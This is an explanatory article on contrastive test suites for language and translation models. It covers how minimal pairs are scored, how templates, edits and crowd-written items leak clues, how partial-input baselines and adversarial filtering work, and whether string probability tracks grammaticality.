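# Whether contrastive test suites measure what they claim: surface heuristics and adversarial filtering in evaluating neural models

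## What is a contrastive test suite, and what is a high score supposed to show?

A contrastive test suite is a collection of items for testing neural models that process language. Each item contains one correct text and one or more wrong versions that differ from it in a single respect. A researcher counts how often the model rates the correct text as most probable.

The simplest item is a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one respect, only one of which is acceptable. *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation* (Vamvas and Sennrich, 2021) uses the pair "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", where only the number of the verb changes. If a model gives "The cats sleep" the higher score, and does the same on many similar pairs, researchers say that it "prefers" verbs that agree with their subjects, which means only that it scores the sentences with those verbs higher.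 Many researchers also make the much bigger claim that the model has learned English agreement.

### How a model scores a sentence

A language model takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Multiply together the probabilities of all the tokens in a sentence, each one given the tokens before it, and the product is the probability of the sentence. Such products are tiny, so in practice researchers add up logarithms. For a sentence $X$ with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and a model with parameters $\theta$:

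$$\text{score}(X)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x_{<i}$ stands for everything before token $x_i$. The logarithm of a probability is negative or zero, so the better score is the one closer to zero. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Token | "The cats sleep." | "The cats sleeps." |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| cats | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| sleep / sleeps | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
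| full stop | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Sum of natural logarithms | −14.73 | −17.32 |

The correct sentence has the higher score, so the item counts as a success. "The cats" adds the same amount (about −8.52) to both sums, so the difference between them comes entirely from the verb and whatever follows it.

The words after the verb can unduly affect which sentence a model prefers. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, a large English suite, point out that a model could favour "The cats are numerous" over "The cats is numerous" simply because "are numerous" is a much likelier phrase than "is numerous", even if it did not rate "are" as likelier than "is" after "The cats". An alternative is to compare only the probabilities of the critical word, given the words before it. They tried both methods on the same data and found broadly similar results overall, though the results differed for some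 individual sets of pairs.

For a translation model the score also depends on the source sentence. Researchers usually divide it by the length of the translation as well, so that a longer candidate does not lose merely because it has more terms to add up. With $X$ now the source sentence and $Y$ a candidate translation of $|Y|$ tokens:

$$\text{score}(Y \mid X)=\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{i=1}^{|Y|}\log p_\theta(y_i \mid X, y_{<i})$$

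Dividing by length can reverse a result. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a correct sentence has five tokens and a total of −15, and its wrong counterpart has four tokens and a total of −14. The wrong sentence has the higher total, but the correct one has the higher average per token, −3.0 compared with −3.5.

In *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026) tested 19 models on the vocative, the form a Ukrainian name takes when a speaker addresses someone by it. The correct vocative forms are on average about half a token longer than the incorrect ones. Switching from summed scores to scores per token raised average accuracy on the vocative from 15.3% to 32.3%, but lowered accuracy on subject–verb agreement from 95.1% to 88.6%. Readers therefore need to know which scoring formula was used to interpret a reported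 accuracy.

### Forced-choice accuracy and chance

Forced-choice accuracy is the share of items on which the model scores the correct text above every alternative. For a set $D$ of minimal pairs, with $s^+$ the correct sentence and $s^-$ the wrong one:

$$\text{Acc}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(s^+,\,s^-)\in D}\mathbb{1}\big[\,\text{score}(s^+)>\text{score}(s^-)\,\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

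Random guessing gets half of all pairs right but only a third of triples, because the correct text has to score higher than both alternatives. An accuracy of 60% is therefore ten percentage points above chance on pairs and almost 27 points above it on triples. *A Large-Scale Test Set for the Evaluation of Context-Aware Pronoun Translation* (Müller, Rios and colleagues, 2018) uses triples built on the German pronouns *er*, *sie* and *es*.

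A model can also score far below chance, as the Ukrainian vocative figures show. An accuracy of 15.3% means that the models chose the wrong form of address in about six cases out of seven. Guessing would not produce that result, so the models have a strong and consistent preference for the wrong form.

The right ceiling is not always 100%, either. When Warstadt and colleagues gave their pairs to people, the majority choice matched the intended answer 96.4% of the time, and individual raters matched it 88.6%.

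### Why researchers wanted such tests

Older measures of quality averaged over all aspects of a system's output. In translation the usual measure was BLEU, which counts how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. *How Grammatical is Character-level Neural Machine Translation?* (Sennrich, 2016) compared three English–German systems, one that wrote its output in word fragments and two that wrote it character by character. Their BLEU scores on one test set were 26.7, 26.0 and 26.2, close enough that one might consider the systems equally good.

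Contrastive pairs revealed differences between the systems that BLEU did not. When more than 15 words separated subject and verb, the word-fragment system chose the right verb form 90.7% of the time, compared with 85.2% and 82.3% for the character-based systems. The character-based systems were better at spelling unfamiliar names, scoring 98.6% and 98.3% against 96.1% for the word-fragment system. BLEU also barely penalizes some of the worst errors a translator can make. Changing *unsicher* ("uncertain") to *sicher* ("certain") reverses the meaning of a sentence, but only one fewer word matches the reference translation.

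Perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts unseen text, had the same problem. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, argue that perplexity combines the effects of grammar, meaning and stock phrases, and that grammar contributes little because most sentences are grammatically simple. They cite a comparison by Tran and colleagues in which the model with slightly better perplexity made three times as many mistakes on difficult cases of agreement.

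Contrastive test suites compare a model's probabilities for two sentences because, as Marvin and Linzen note, no fixed threshold could identify grammatical sentences. There are infinitely many grammatical sentences and their probabilities cannot add up to more than one, so some must fall below any threshold. A long grammatical sentence full of rare words will often be less probable than a short ungrammatical one. Pairing each sentence with a near-copy of itself removes most of the effect of length and word frequency.

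### How the method spread

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) tested subject-verb agreement in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*. They took about 1.35 million sentences from Wikipedia, cut each one off before a present-tense verb, and checked whether a network could tell if the verb should be singular or plural. The interesting cases look like "The keys to the cabinet", where the nearest noun (the "attractor") has the opposite number from the subject. Sennrich applied the idea to translation with about 97,000 pairs, each consisting of a human translation and a copy with one error inserted.

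Marvin and Linzen then built about 350,000 pairs of English sentences from templates. They compared whole sentences instead of single words because some errors come from a combination of words rather than any single word. For example, "No students have ever lived here" is grammatical, but "Most students have ever lived here" is not, because "most" cannot be combined with "ever" in this way. "Ever" is a negative polarity item, a word that needs a negative or similar setting.

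BLiMP widened the range to twelve grammatical phenomena, with 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each. The best model tested, GPT-2, scored 81.5%. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) later extended agreement tests to 101 languages, with 128,321 pairs. Several models scored 99% or more on English, but the best average across all the languages was 90.2%, and accuracy was lower mainly in languages that are rare on the web.

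Contrastive test suites are still heavily used. *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) covers polarity items in 33 languages. Polarity items were among the hardest phenomena for earlier models, but the twelve multilingual models in this study averaged 98.5% on the English pairs. Such high scores make it important to know what they are evidence for.

### From a preference to an ability

Psychologists faced this problem long before anyone tested a neural network, because they can't measure traits like extraversion directly. They say a good test has construct validity. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) define this for AI benchmarks as how far a score supports claims about what the benchmark is meant to measure. They break a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim about the phenomenon. For an agreement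 suite, the phenomenon is command of agreement, the task is choosing between two sentences, the metric is forced-choice accuracy, and the claim is that the model knows how verbs agree. Of the 445 language-model benchmarks they reviewed, 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity.

One kind of evidence comes from other tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out two classic requirements: scores on different tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and the pattern of correlations should separate that ability from others (discriminant validity). But one can also examine the argument from score to ability directly. Written out, it runs like this:

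1. In each item, the text labelled correct really is correct, and the alternatives are wrong in the respect under test.
2. The model scores the correct text highest far more often than chance would allow.
3. It does so because it has the ability in question, and not because something easier gives the same answers.
4. A model that ranks ready-made texts correctly will also get the phenomenon right when it produces text of its own.

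The accuracy figure establishes only the second of these.

A test suite may label a correct sentence as an error. In Turkish, a plural subject can take a plural or a singular verb, and the singular is more common. Jumelet and colleagues point out that a carelessly written script would label the singular version an error, which would lower the score of a model that handles Turkish well. They use statistics from annotated text to screen out such cases.

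Human checks give some idea of how often labels are wrong. Güven and colleagues collected 638 judgements on pairs in 17 languages. In 9.6% of these judgements, raters flagged the pair as lacking the intended contrast; for English the figure was 30%. Those rates probably overstate the problem across the suite, because a third of each sample was made up of the pairs on which models had most strongly preferred the "wrong" sentence. They then corrected or discarded the flagged items. In the Ukrainian suite, two raters both rejected the official answer on only 1.1% of the pairs they checked.

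A surface heuristic is a rule, based on features such as word frequency, position or overlap, that often gives the right answer without the ability being tested. One example is making the verb agree with the most recent noun. Linzen and colleagues trained a network on only the nouns before each verb, without the other words that would reveal the sentence's structure. It still predicted correctly whether the verb should be singular or plural about 95% of the time. Someone who saw only that score might well have concluded that the network had learned grammar.

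Heuristics also appear in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) describes the rule that a second sentence follows from the first whenever all its words appear in the first. The rule works for "The banker near the judge saw the actor" and "The banker saw the actor", but fails for "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors".

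Sometimes the cue is an artifact, a pattern that gives away the answer and was left by the people or programs that made the dataset. The standard check for artifacts is a partial-input baseline, a model that isn't given the part of the input the task is supposed to require (a "blind" model, if the missing part is an image). Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on only the second sentence of each inference item. It labelled 67% of one well-known test set correctly, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 34.3%. The crowd workers who wrote the items had left many different clues. Words like "nobody" and "no" pointed to a contradiction, general words like "animal" and "outdoors" pointed to a sentence that follows from the first, and long sentences were more often ones that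 might or might not be true. Even the most telling words were fairly rare, so no single clue explains the result.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) notes that the success of such a baseline proves that a cue exists, but not that other models rely on it. Data can still contain cues when such a baseline fails. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes a dataset with half of a secret code planted in each sentence. Neither sentence gives the answer on its own, but a model that sees both can read off every label without doing any inference.

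One popular remedy is adversarial filtering, which removes or replaces test items, or the wrong answers offered in them, that are easy for a chosen model (the adversary). *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced a widely used version called AFLite, which repeatedly drops the items that simple classifiers predict most reliably. AFLite is appealing because nobody has to know in advance what the cues are. But *Judging by the Cover* (2026) calls it blunter than a filter aimed at named cues, because it discards the items that are easiest for the classifiers regardless of why they are easy.

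A model's choice between sentences that someone else wrote may not predict how it translates. Sennrich acknowledged this limit from the start. A model can rate the correct translation above the faulty one and still produce a third translation with the same fault. It can also fail the comparison but translate the sentence well. According to Müller and colleagues, the comparison shows only that the model gives the reference a higher probability than the variant. Vamvas and Sennrich still consider minimal pairs useful, but they recommend that anyone who wants to speak of a model's "knowledge" or "abilities" support the score with evidence from a more natural setting.

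## How are the test items built, and how do clues get into them?

Test makers need thousands of pairs. Some generate the sentences from templates, some edit existing sentences or translations, and some have people or language models write new ones. Each method tends to leave its own kind of clue.

### Templates

Warstadt and colleagues built BLiMP from templates. Each template fixed the order of phrases in a pair, and a script filled the slots from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 words. The researchers had labelled these words with grammatical and semantic features so that the nouns and verbs would usually fit together. One template produced pairs like "The truck has clearly tipped over" and "The truck has ever tipped over".

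Some of BLiMP's generated sentences are odd, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues argue that this does little harm because both sentences in a pair are equally odd. That seems right, but a bigger problem is that all 1,000 pairs in each of the 67 sets share one structure, so a cue that works for one pair will often work for the rest of its set.

In one BLiMP set, for example, "that" is always right and "who" is always wrong, as in "Danielle finds out that many organizations have alarmed Chad". In another, "who" is always right, as in "Nina has learned who most men sound like". An LSTM (an older kind of neural network) scored 97% on the first set and 43% on the second. On versions with longer sentences, it scored 97% and 14%. A model that always gave "that" the higher probability would score 100% and 0%, so the 97% is weak evidence that the network had learned when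 English allows each word. Warstadt and colleagues warn readers to look at several sets before drawing conclusions about any one grammatical concept.

Templates can also produce very little variety. Taktasheva, Bazhukov and colleagues (2024) report in *RuBLiMP* that the Russian part of CLAMS, an earlier template suite, has about 40,000 grammatical sentences but only 126 different words and 70 sentence patterns. They judged 20% of the pairs implausible and found that another 15% did not isolate the intended phenomenon.

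### Edited sentences and translations

The main alternative is to take real sentences and make them ungrammatical. Jumelet and colleagues built MultiBLiMP from treebanks, which are collections of sentences with the grammatical role of every word marked. Their program finds a subject and its verb, then changes the verb's form, turning "The boys walk" into "The boys walks".

They counted how often subjects and verbs match, to screen out cases like the Turkish plural. A plural subject that comes before its verb takes a plural verb 98.9% of the time in the Dutch treebanks, but only 16.1% in the Turkish ones. The program produced 1.4 million pairs, of which they kept at most 100 for each type of agreement in each language. They favoured rarer words and constructions so that the most common ones would not dominate.

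Taktasheva and colleagues made 45,000 Russian pairs in a similar way, from Wikipedia, news articles and digitized books. The pairs contain about 86,500 different words and 24,600 sentence patterns, far more than CLAMS. But scanned books contain recognition errors, and automatic parsers sometimes analyze a sentence incorrectly. Güven and colleagues examined the pairs their raters had flagged and traced most of the faults to the source sentences. Either the treebank sentence was already odd, or it contained an idiom and the edit broke the idiom instead of the grammatical rule.

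A less obvious clue is that the correct sentence already exists somewhere, often on the web, while the wrong one usually doesn't, so a model may have seen the correct one during training. Taktasheva and colleagues used a statistical test to remove sentences that any of their 25 models had probably seen. This lowered most models' accuracy, in some cases by about 12 percentage points. Memorization may not explain the whole drop, because the test may also keep more sentences with rare words, which are harder anyway.

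How a model splits words into tokens also affects its score. Jumelet and colleagues found that models were more likely to choose the wrong sentence when the correct verb had more tokens than the incorrect one. This effect has nothing to do with grammar, and it will help the model in pairs where the incorrect verb has more tokens.

Sennrich edited translations instead. The starting point was 22,191 English sentences with human translations into German, and simple rules turned these into about 97,000 pairs, known as LingEval97. The rules introduce five kinds of error:

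| Error | Correct German | Edited German |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong article | *des amerikanischen Kongresses* | *der amerikanischen Kongresses* |
| Wrong number on the verb | *dass der Plan verabschiedet wird* | *dass der Plan verabschiedet werden* |
| Wrong verb particle | *er ruht sich aus* | *er ruht sich an* |
| Negation added or removed | *das Timing ist unsicher* | *das Timing ist sicher* |
| Misspelt name | *Senator Ensigns Büro* | *Senator Enisgns Büro* |

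Most of these errors can be spotted without the English. Anyone who knows German can reject *er ruht sich an*, so a model could choose correctly while ignoring the English. The pronoun *sie* is an exception, because it means "she" with a singular verb and "they" with a plural one. Changing the verb's number gives another correct German sentence with a different meaning, so the model may need the English to know which is right. The three systems that Sennrich trained scored between 87.0% and 87.2% on 2,520 pairs of this kind, and between 91.2% and 93.4% on subject–verb agreement as a whole.

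The direction of an edit can also be a clue. Sennrich's word-fragment system scored 97.9% when the wrong translation had an extra negation, but 91.5% when it was missing one. Sennrich concludes that translation systems tend to drop negations. That may well be true, but a general preference for sentences without a negation would produce the same pattern.

### Pairs written by people or by language models

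Some tests take too much ingenuity to generate by rule. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ only in a word or phrase, and that difference changes what a pronoun refers to. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) uses examples from a dataset of this type. In "People raise dogs because they are obedient", "they" means the dogs. In "People raise dogs because they are afraid of thieves", it means the people. Both readings are grammatical, so a reader has to know something about dogs and thieves to choose between them.

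The twin format blocks some simple shortcuts. A model that always chooses the nearest noun gets one twin right and the other wrong, so it scores 50% on pairs like this one. But the phrase that changes can reveal the answer. "Obedient" appears with "dogs" much more often than with "people", and a model could use that association without working out what the sentence means.

Experts don't always write the kind of pair a suite needs. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) excluded LINDSEA, a suite with hand-written Indonesian pairs, partly because some pairs differ in plausibility rather than grammaticality.

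Writing pairs by hand is slow, so test makers now often use a language model to generate more. BLiMP-NL, a Dutch suite from 2025, has ten handwritten pairs for each contrast and 90 more that ChatGPT generated and the researchers checked. *BLiMP-RO* (Popa, Feroiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method for Romanian, with 493 handwritten pairs and another 5,942 that Claude Opus 5.5 generated and that passed human checks.

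All four pretrained models that Popa and colleagues tested scored higher on the machine-written pairs. EuroLLM, a multilingual model, rose from 82% to 91%, and RoBERT, a Romanian one, rose from 92% to 95%. But the small models they trained on 10 million words of children's video captions did slightly worse on the machine-written pairs, so those pairs are not simply easier. One possible explanation is that a language model writes the sort of sentence that is most predictable to other large language models.

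In BLiMP-RO, the machine wrote both sentences of each extra pair. The risk of a clue is greater when a person writes the right text and a machine writes only the distractor (the wrong text), because any difference between human and machine writing can then help a model pick the right answer. Tests that match captions to images carry the same risk when their wrong captions are generated by rule.

### How writers give the answer away: natural language inference

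Natural language inference is the best-studied case of writers leaving clues. Each item has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The hypothesis gets one of three labels: entailment if it is definitely true given the premise, contradiction if it is definitely false, and neutral if it might be either.

Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 such items. Each worker saw the caption of a photo and wrote one hypothesis for each label. In a typical example from Gururangan and colleagues, the caption described a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailment was that the dock had at least three people on it. The neutral hypothesis was that the woman was selling the sticks "to help provide for her family", and the contradiction was "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks".

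Each sentence is a reasonable answer, but a worker who has to write many of them will look for a quick recipe. Making the premise vaguer gives an entailment, adding a purpose gives a neutral sentence, and adding "not" gives a contradiction. Once many workers use the same recipes, the hypothesis alone often reveals the label.

Without the premise, Gururangan and colleagues' classifier scored 67% on SNLI and 53.9% on MultiNLI, which covers more kinds of text. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 35.4% on MultiNLI.

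Some of the clues may come from the instructions given to workers. SNLI's guidelines used the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of entailment, which may be why "animal" and "outdoors" became signs of entailment. The neutral example added "to catch a stick", and purpose clauses became a sign of neutral hypotheses. Workers probably also made entailments by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of SNLI's entailments, every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the other hypotheses.

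Poliak and colleagues ran the same kind of test on ten datasets, using a neural network that read only the hypothesis. This table compares its accuracy with that of always giving the most common label:

| Dataset | Where the hypotheses came from | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowd workers, from photo captions | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI | Crowd workers, from varied texts | 55.5% | 35.5% |
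| SPR | Templates about the people and things in a sentence | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | School science questions and answers | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | Automatic systems | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| FN+ | The premise with a word replaced automatically | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| Add-one RTE | The premise with an adjective added or removed | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| SICK | Existing sentences edited by rule | 56.9% | 56.9% |
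| DPR | A sentence with its pronoun replaced by a noun | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| MPE | Simplified photo captions | 42.4% | 42.4% |

The relative gains are by far the largest on the two datasets for which people wrote hypotheses to fit a given label. Automatically built datasets can also contain clues. On SPR, one such dataset, the network scored 86.6%, while the best published result at the time was 80.6%, from a system that could read both sentences.

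To find the telltale words, Poliak and colleagues calculated how often each word $w$ appears with each label $l$:

$$p(l \mid w)=\frac{\text{count}(w,l)}{\text{count}(w)}$$

A value near 1 means that the word alone nearly determines the answer. In the SNLI data examined, all 52 hypotheses with "Nobody" were contradictions, as were 88% of the 108 with "sleeping". "Asleep" and "sleeps" were also on the list. Most of the photos show people doing something, so an easy way to contradict that is to write that they are asleep.

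The clues in FN+ came instead from replacing a word automatically to create each "not entailed" item, which sometimes produced nonsense like "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues checked 100 hypotheses that their network had labelled correctly, 50 as entailed and 50 as not entailed. They found that 88% of the entailed hypotheses were grammatical, but only 20% of the others were. The network could apparently do better than chance by detecting ungrammatical sentences.

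### What a partial-input baseline proves

When a model succeeds without the premise, the hypotheses must contain information about the labels, but that information need not be an artifact. In SPR, the network correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient". Poliak and colleagues point out that this is knowledge about the world, which a language system ought to have. Being able to answer from that knowledge alone is still a problem for the test, which is supposed to measure whether a model can draw a conclusion from the premise.

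The failure of such a baseline is even harder to interpret. On SICK, the network did no better than the most common label, yet Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work in which negation and word overlap predicted SICK's labels very well. A hypothesis-only baseline can't detect overlap because it sees only one of the two sentences. In DPR, the dataset with the dogs and thieves, the hypothesis is the whole premise with the pronoun filled in, so hiding the premise removes almost no information. The network's 50% on DPR shows only that this network could not do the task.

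Gururangan and colleagues also looked for evidence that models given both sentences use these clues. They called an item Easy if their hypothesis-only classifier got it right and Hard if it didn't, then tested three strong models of this kind. On SNLI, the models scored 92.4% to 93.4% on Easy items and 69.4% to 72.7% on Hard ones. On MultiNLI, the best of them scored 87.6% on Easy items and 64.1% on Hard ones.

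Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap suggests that artifacts raise the scores but does not show by how much. A model that copied the classifier's answers would get every Hard item wrong, but these models got about 70% of SNLI's Hard items right, so they must also have been doing something else. The Hard items may also be more difficult for reasons unrelated to the missing clue. A more direct test would be to change the clue in an item and check whether the model's answer changes.

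Deleting the Easy items can create new clues. If someone removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a sign of the other two labels. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing such words across the labels instead. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) keeps the data unchanged and alters the training, using a hypothesis-only model so that the main model learns less from items whose labels can be predicted from the hypothesis alone.

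### Checking the labels with people

Even a test without clues is useless if its labels are wrong, and labels assigned by rules are sometimes wrong. *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2020) uses rules to edit inference items and assign the new labels. One rule puts the premise in the past tense and the hypothesis in the future tense, then labels the pair neutral. That label is wrong for "Alice died" and "Alice will be eating", which contradict each other. Three experts checked 100 edited items and agreed with 79% of the labels.

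The 96.4% agreement with BLiMP's labels is much better, but it comes from a small sample. Warstadt and colleagues had 20 people judge five pairs from each of the 67 sets, which gave 6,700 judgements but covered only 335 pairs, or 0.5% of the suite. A set passed if the majority agreed with the label on at least four of its five pairs, and they left out two further sets that failed. Five pairs are enough to reveal a broken template, but often not a moderately faulty one. If a fifth of the pairs in a set were wrong, a random sample of five would still pass about 74% of the time.

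Suites made from real sentences need larger samples for checking, because one good pair is weaker evidence that the next is good. Taktasheva and colleagues had linguistics students check 2,350 Russian pairs, and the students accepted 94.35% on average. Jumelet and colleagues had 101 languages to cover, so they could do only spot checks in some of them.

Some recent suites have been checked much more. Popa and colleagues had between 50 and 56 Romanian speakers judge each hand-written item. They discarded 13 items with flaws, such as a second error in the same sentence, and eight without a consistent answer. In pairs where one sentence was meant to be ungrammatical, the speakers chose the other sentence 96% of the time. Two or three people checked each machine-written pair, and Popa and colleagues kept only the pairs that every checker accepted.

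Even near-unanimous agreement does not prove that the rejected sentence is ungrammatical. Popa and colleagues asked people which sentence was more natural, and included 20 items in which both sentences are grammatical but one sounds better. On those items, people chose the expected sentence 97.1% of the time, slightly more often than on the items with a real error. BLiMP-NL avoided this problem by also asking people to rate how acceptable the sentences were, which can show when the "wrong" sentence is acceptable but less preferred.

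## When does a preference for the right sentence reflect knowledge of grammar?

Even if every label in a test suite is correct, the suite compares probabilities, and probability is not the same as grammaticality. Linguists have known this since Noam Chomsky's *Syntactic Structures* (1957), which gave the example "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". The sentence was extremely improbable when Chomsky wrote it, but English speakers can tell that it is grammatical and that "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" is not. Chomsky predicted that if word sequences were ranked by their statistical resemblance to English, grammatical and ungrammatical ones would appear throughout the list.

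Recent critics have applied the same point to language models. The linguist Roni Katzir wrote in 2023 that the distinction between likelihood and grammaticality is "entirely foreign" to these models. Danny Fox and Katzir later conceded that the two sometimes match closely enough for probabilities to be informative.

Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024), in *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*, object to testing models on paired sentences. People can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without seeing a corrected version, so a model that needs the comparison differs from people. If probability revealed grammaticality, the researchers argue, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They also see a double standard in testing models with methods that nobody can apply to humans. In *Reply to Hu et al* (2024), they argue that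 this double standard makes models look better than they are.

### A sentence's probability depends on its message

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, give the most detailed reply. They start with how a sentence gets into a body of text. Someone has a message to express and puts it into words, either correctly or with an error. The probability of a sentence $s$ adds up all the ways in which this could have produced it:

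$$P(s)=\sum_{m}\sum_{g\in\{0,1\}}P(s\mid m,g)\,P(g\mid m)\,P(m)$$

Here $m$ is a message, and $g$ is 1 if the writer follows the grammar and 0 if not. A message includes the choice between equivalent wordings, so "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" count as two messages. Under this convention, every message has exactly one correct sentence.

They also need a model of errors. At each step the writer makes an error with a small probability $\epsilon$, and there are $K$ different errors to choose from. The probability of making exactly $d$ errors is then about $(1-\epsilon)\epsilon^d$. The comparison between the two sentences of a pair follows in three steps:

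1. The correct sentence $s$ appears when the writer has message $m$ in mind and makes no errors, so $P(s)\approx(1-\epsilon)P(m)$. Someone could also produce $s$ while trying to say something else, but this adds little as long as errors are rare and no far likelier message is only an error or two away.
2. The wrong sentence $s'$ is one error away from the correct sentence for some message $m'$. The writer must have $m'$ in mind, make exactly one error, and make the one error out of $K$ that produces $s'$. This gives $P(s')\approx(1-\epsilon)\frac{\epsilon}{K}P(m')$.
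3. Dividing the first probability by the second gives

$$\frac{P(s)}{P(s')}\approx\frac{K}{\epsilon}\cdot\frac{P(m)}{P(m')}$$

If both sentences come from the same message, the last fraction is 1 and the ratio is $K/\epsilon$. Since $\epsilon$ is much smaller than 1 and $K$ is at least 1, the correct sentence must be more probable. But if the messages differ, the ratio of their probabilities can outweigh the effect of grammar.

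Suppose that $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and that there are 20 possible errors, so $K/\epsilon$ is 2,000. (These numbers are invented.)

| Probability of the wrong sentence's message, relative to the correct one's | Probability of the correct sentence divided by that of the wrong one | More probable sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2,000 | Correct |
| 100 times as high | 20 | Correct |
| 10,000 times as high | 0.2 | Wrong |

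In the last row, the wrong sentence is five times as probable as the correct one, even though the penalty for the error is as large as in the first row. Someone who saw only which sentence was more probable would conclude that the model had not detected the error.

Hu and colleagues give the example of "Cordelia went to the store herself" and "He went to the store herself". The second sentence is ungrammatical, but is probably a botched version of "She went to the store herself" or "He went to the store himself". People write about an unnamed "he" or "she" far more often than about someone called Cordelia, so a model could give the second sentence the higher probability even if it had learned how reflexive pronouns work. Comparing "Cordelia went to the store herself" with "Cordelia went to the store himself" would be a much fairer test, because Cordelia appears in both.

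A small experiment with GPT-2 shows the same thing in practice. Hu and colleagues combined "the" or "a", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges" to make eight strings. The three grammatical strings, "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge", were more probable on average than the other five. But strings about a single moon also tended to be more probable, presumably because people mostly write about Earth's one moon, and GPT-2 gave the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge".

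Those two strings differ by one letter, and Hu and colleagues count them as one of the seven minimal pairs in the set. This fits poorly with their definition, which requires the wrong sentence to be very probably a failed attempt at the correct one. "The moon emerge" looks more like a failed attempt at "The moon emerges". So a one-letter difference does not guarantee that two sentences share a message. Number agreement is especially prone to this problem because changing either the noun or the verb will usually repair the wrong sentence.

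### Three predictions and how they fared

Hu and colleagues derived three predictions from this framework and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. For the English pairs, they used GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B. For the Chinese pairs, they used two models trained on Chinese text.

They first predicted that the log probabilities of the two sentences in a pair would be correlated, because both depend on how probable the message is. If probability depended on grammar alone, all ungrammatical sentences would have about the same probability, close to zero. They tested the prediction on BLiMP, two other English collections and two Chinese ones. One of the English collections included deliberately implausible sentences, because an odd message should not affect the comparison as long as both sentences share it.

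The correlation was strong and positive across the datasets and models. It generally weakened as the two sentences differed more in meaning. Hu and colleagues measured this difference with a separate model that represents sentences as points in space. These results are good evidence that probability depends on more than grammar, but weaker evidence for their account, because two sentences that share nearly all their words would have similar probabilities under almost any language model, including one that had learned no grammar.

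The second prediction concerned human judgements. If the two sentences in a pair share a message, the difference between their log probabilities should depend mainly on the error, and so should the difference between their human ratings. The rating of a single sentence, like its log probability, reflects more than grammar. Lau, Armendariz and colleagues (2020), in *How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?*, note that acceptability depends on meaning, context and even sentence length as well as syntax.

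The English data came from example sentences in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*, which native speakers had rated one at a time on a seven-point scale. The Chinese data came from a syntax textbook. Linguists had not always matched their examples closely. For example, one pair contrasted a sentence about falling apples with "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". Hu and colleagues therefore dropped the quarter of pairs whose sentences differed most in spelling.

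Differences in rating correlated with differences in log probability in both languages. In English, the correlation generally weakened as the two sentences grew further apart in meaning, as predicted, but Chinese showed no clear trend. Hu and colleagues suggest that the Chinese pairs varied less in how well matched they were, or that the model used to measure their meaning was worse. Splitting the 213 Chinese pairs into ten groups also left only about 21 in each, too few to show a trend reliably.

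Their third prediction, a reply to the demand for a threshold, is that the probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences should overlap heavily once the pairs are broken up, because messages vary so much in probability. The natural logarithm of 2,000 is about 7.6, so in the invented example a grammatical sentence has a log probability 7.6 higher than its ungrammatical partner. If the log probabilities of messages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, a randomly chosen grammatical sentence will be more probable than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one only about 70% of the time. Yet the same model would choose correctly in every pair with a shared message.

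Hu and colleagues pooled the sentences from five English datasets and measured the chance that a random grammatical sentence outscores a random ungrammatical one, known as the AUC. A value of 0.5 means no separation, and 1 means that a single threshold would separate the two groups perfectly. Neither raw log probability nor any of four adjusted versions of it exceeded 0.75. On matched pairs, the models preferred the grammatical sentence about 80% of the time.

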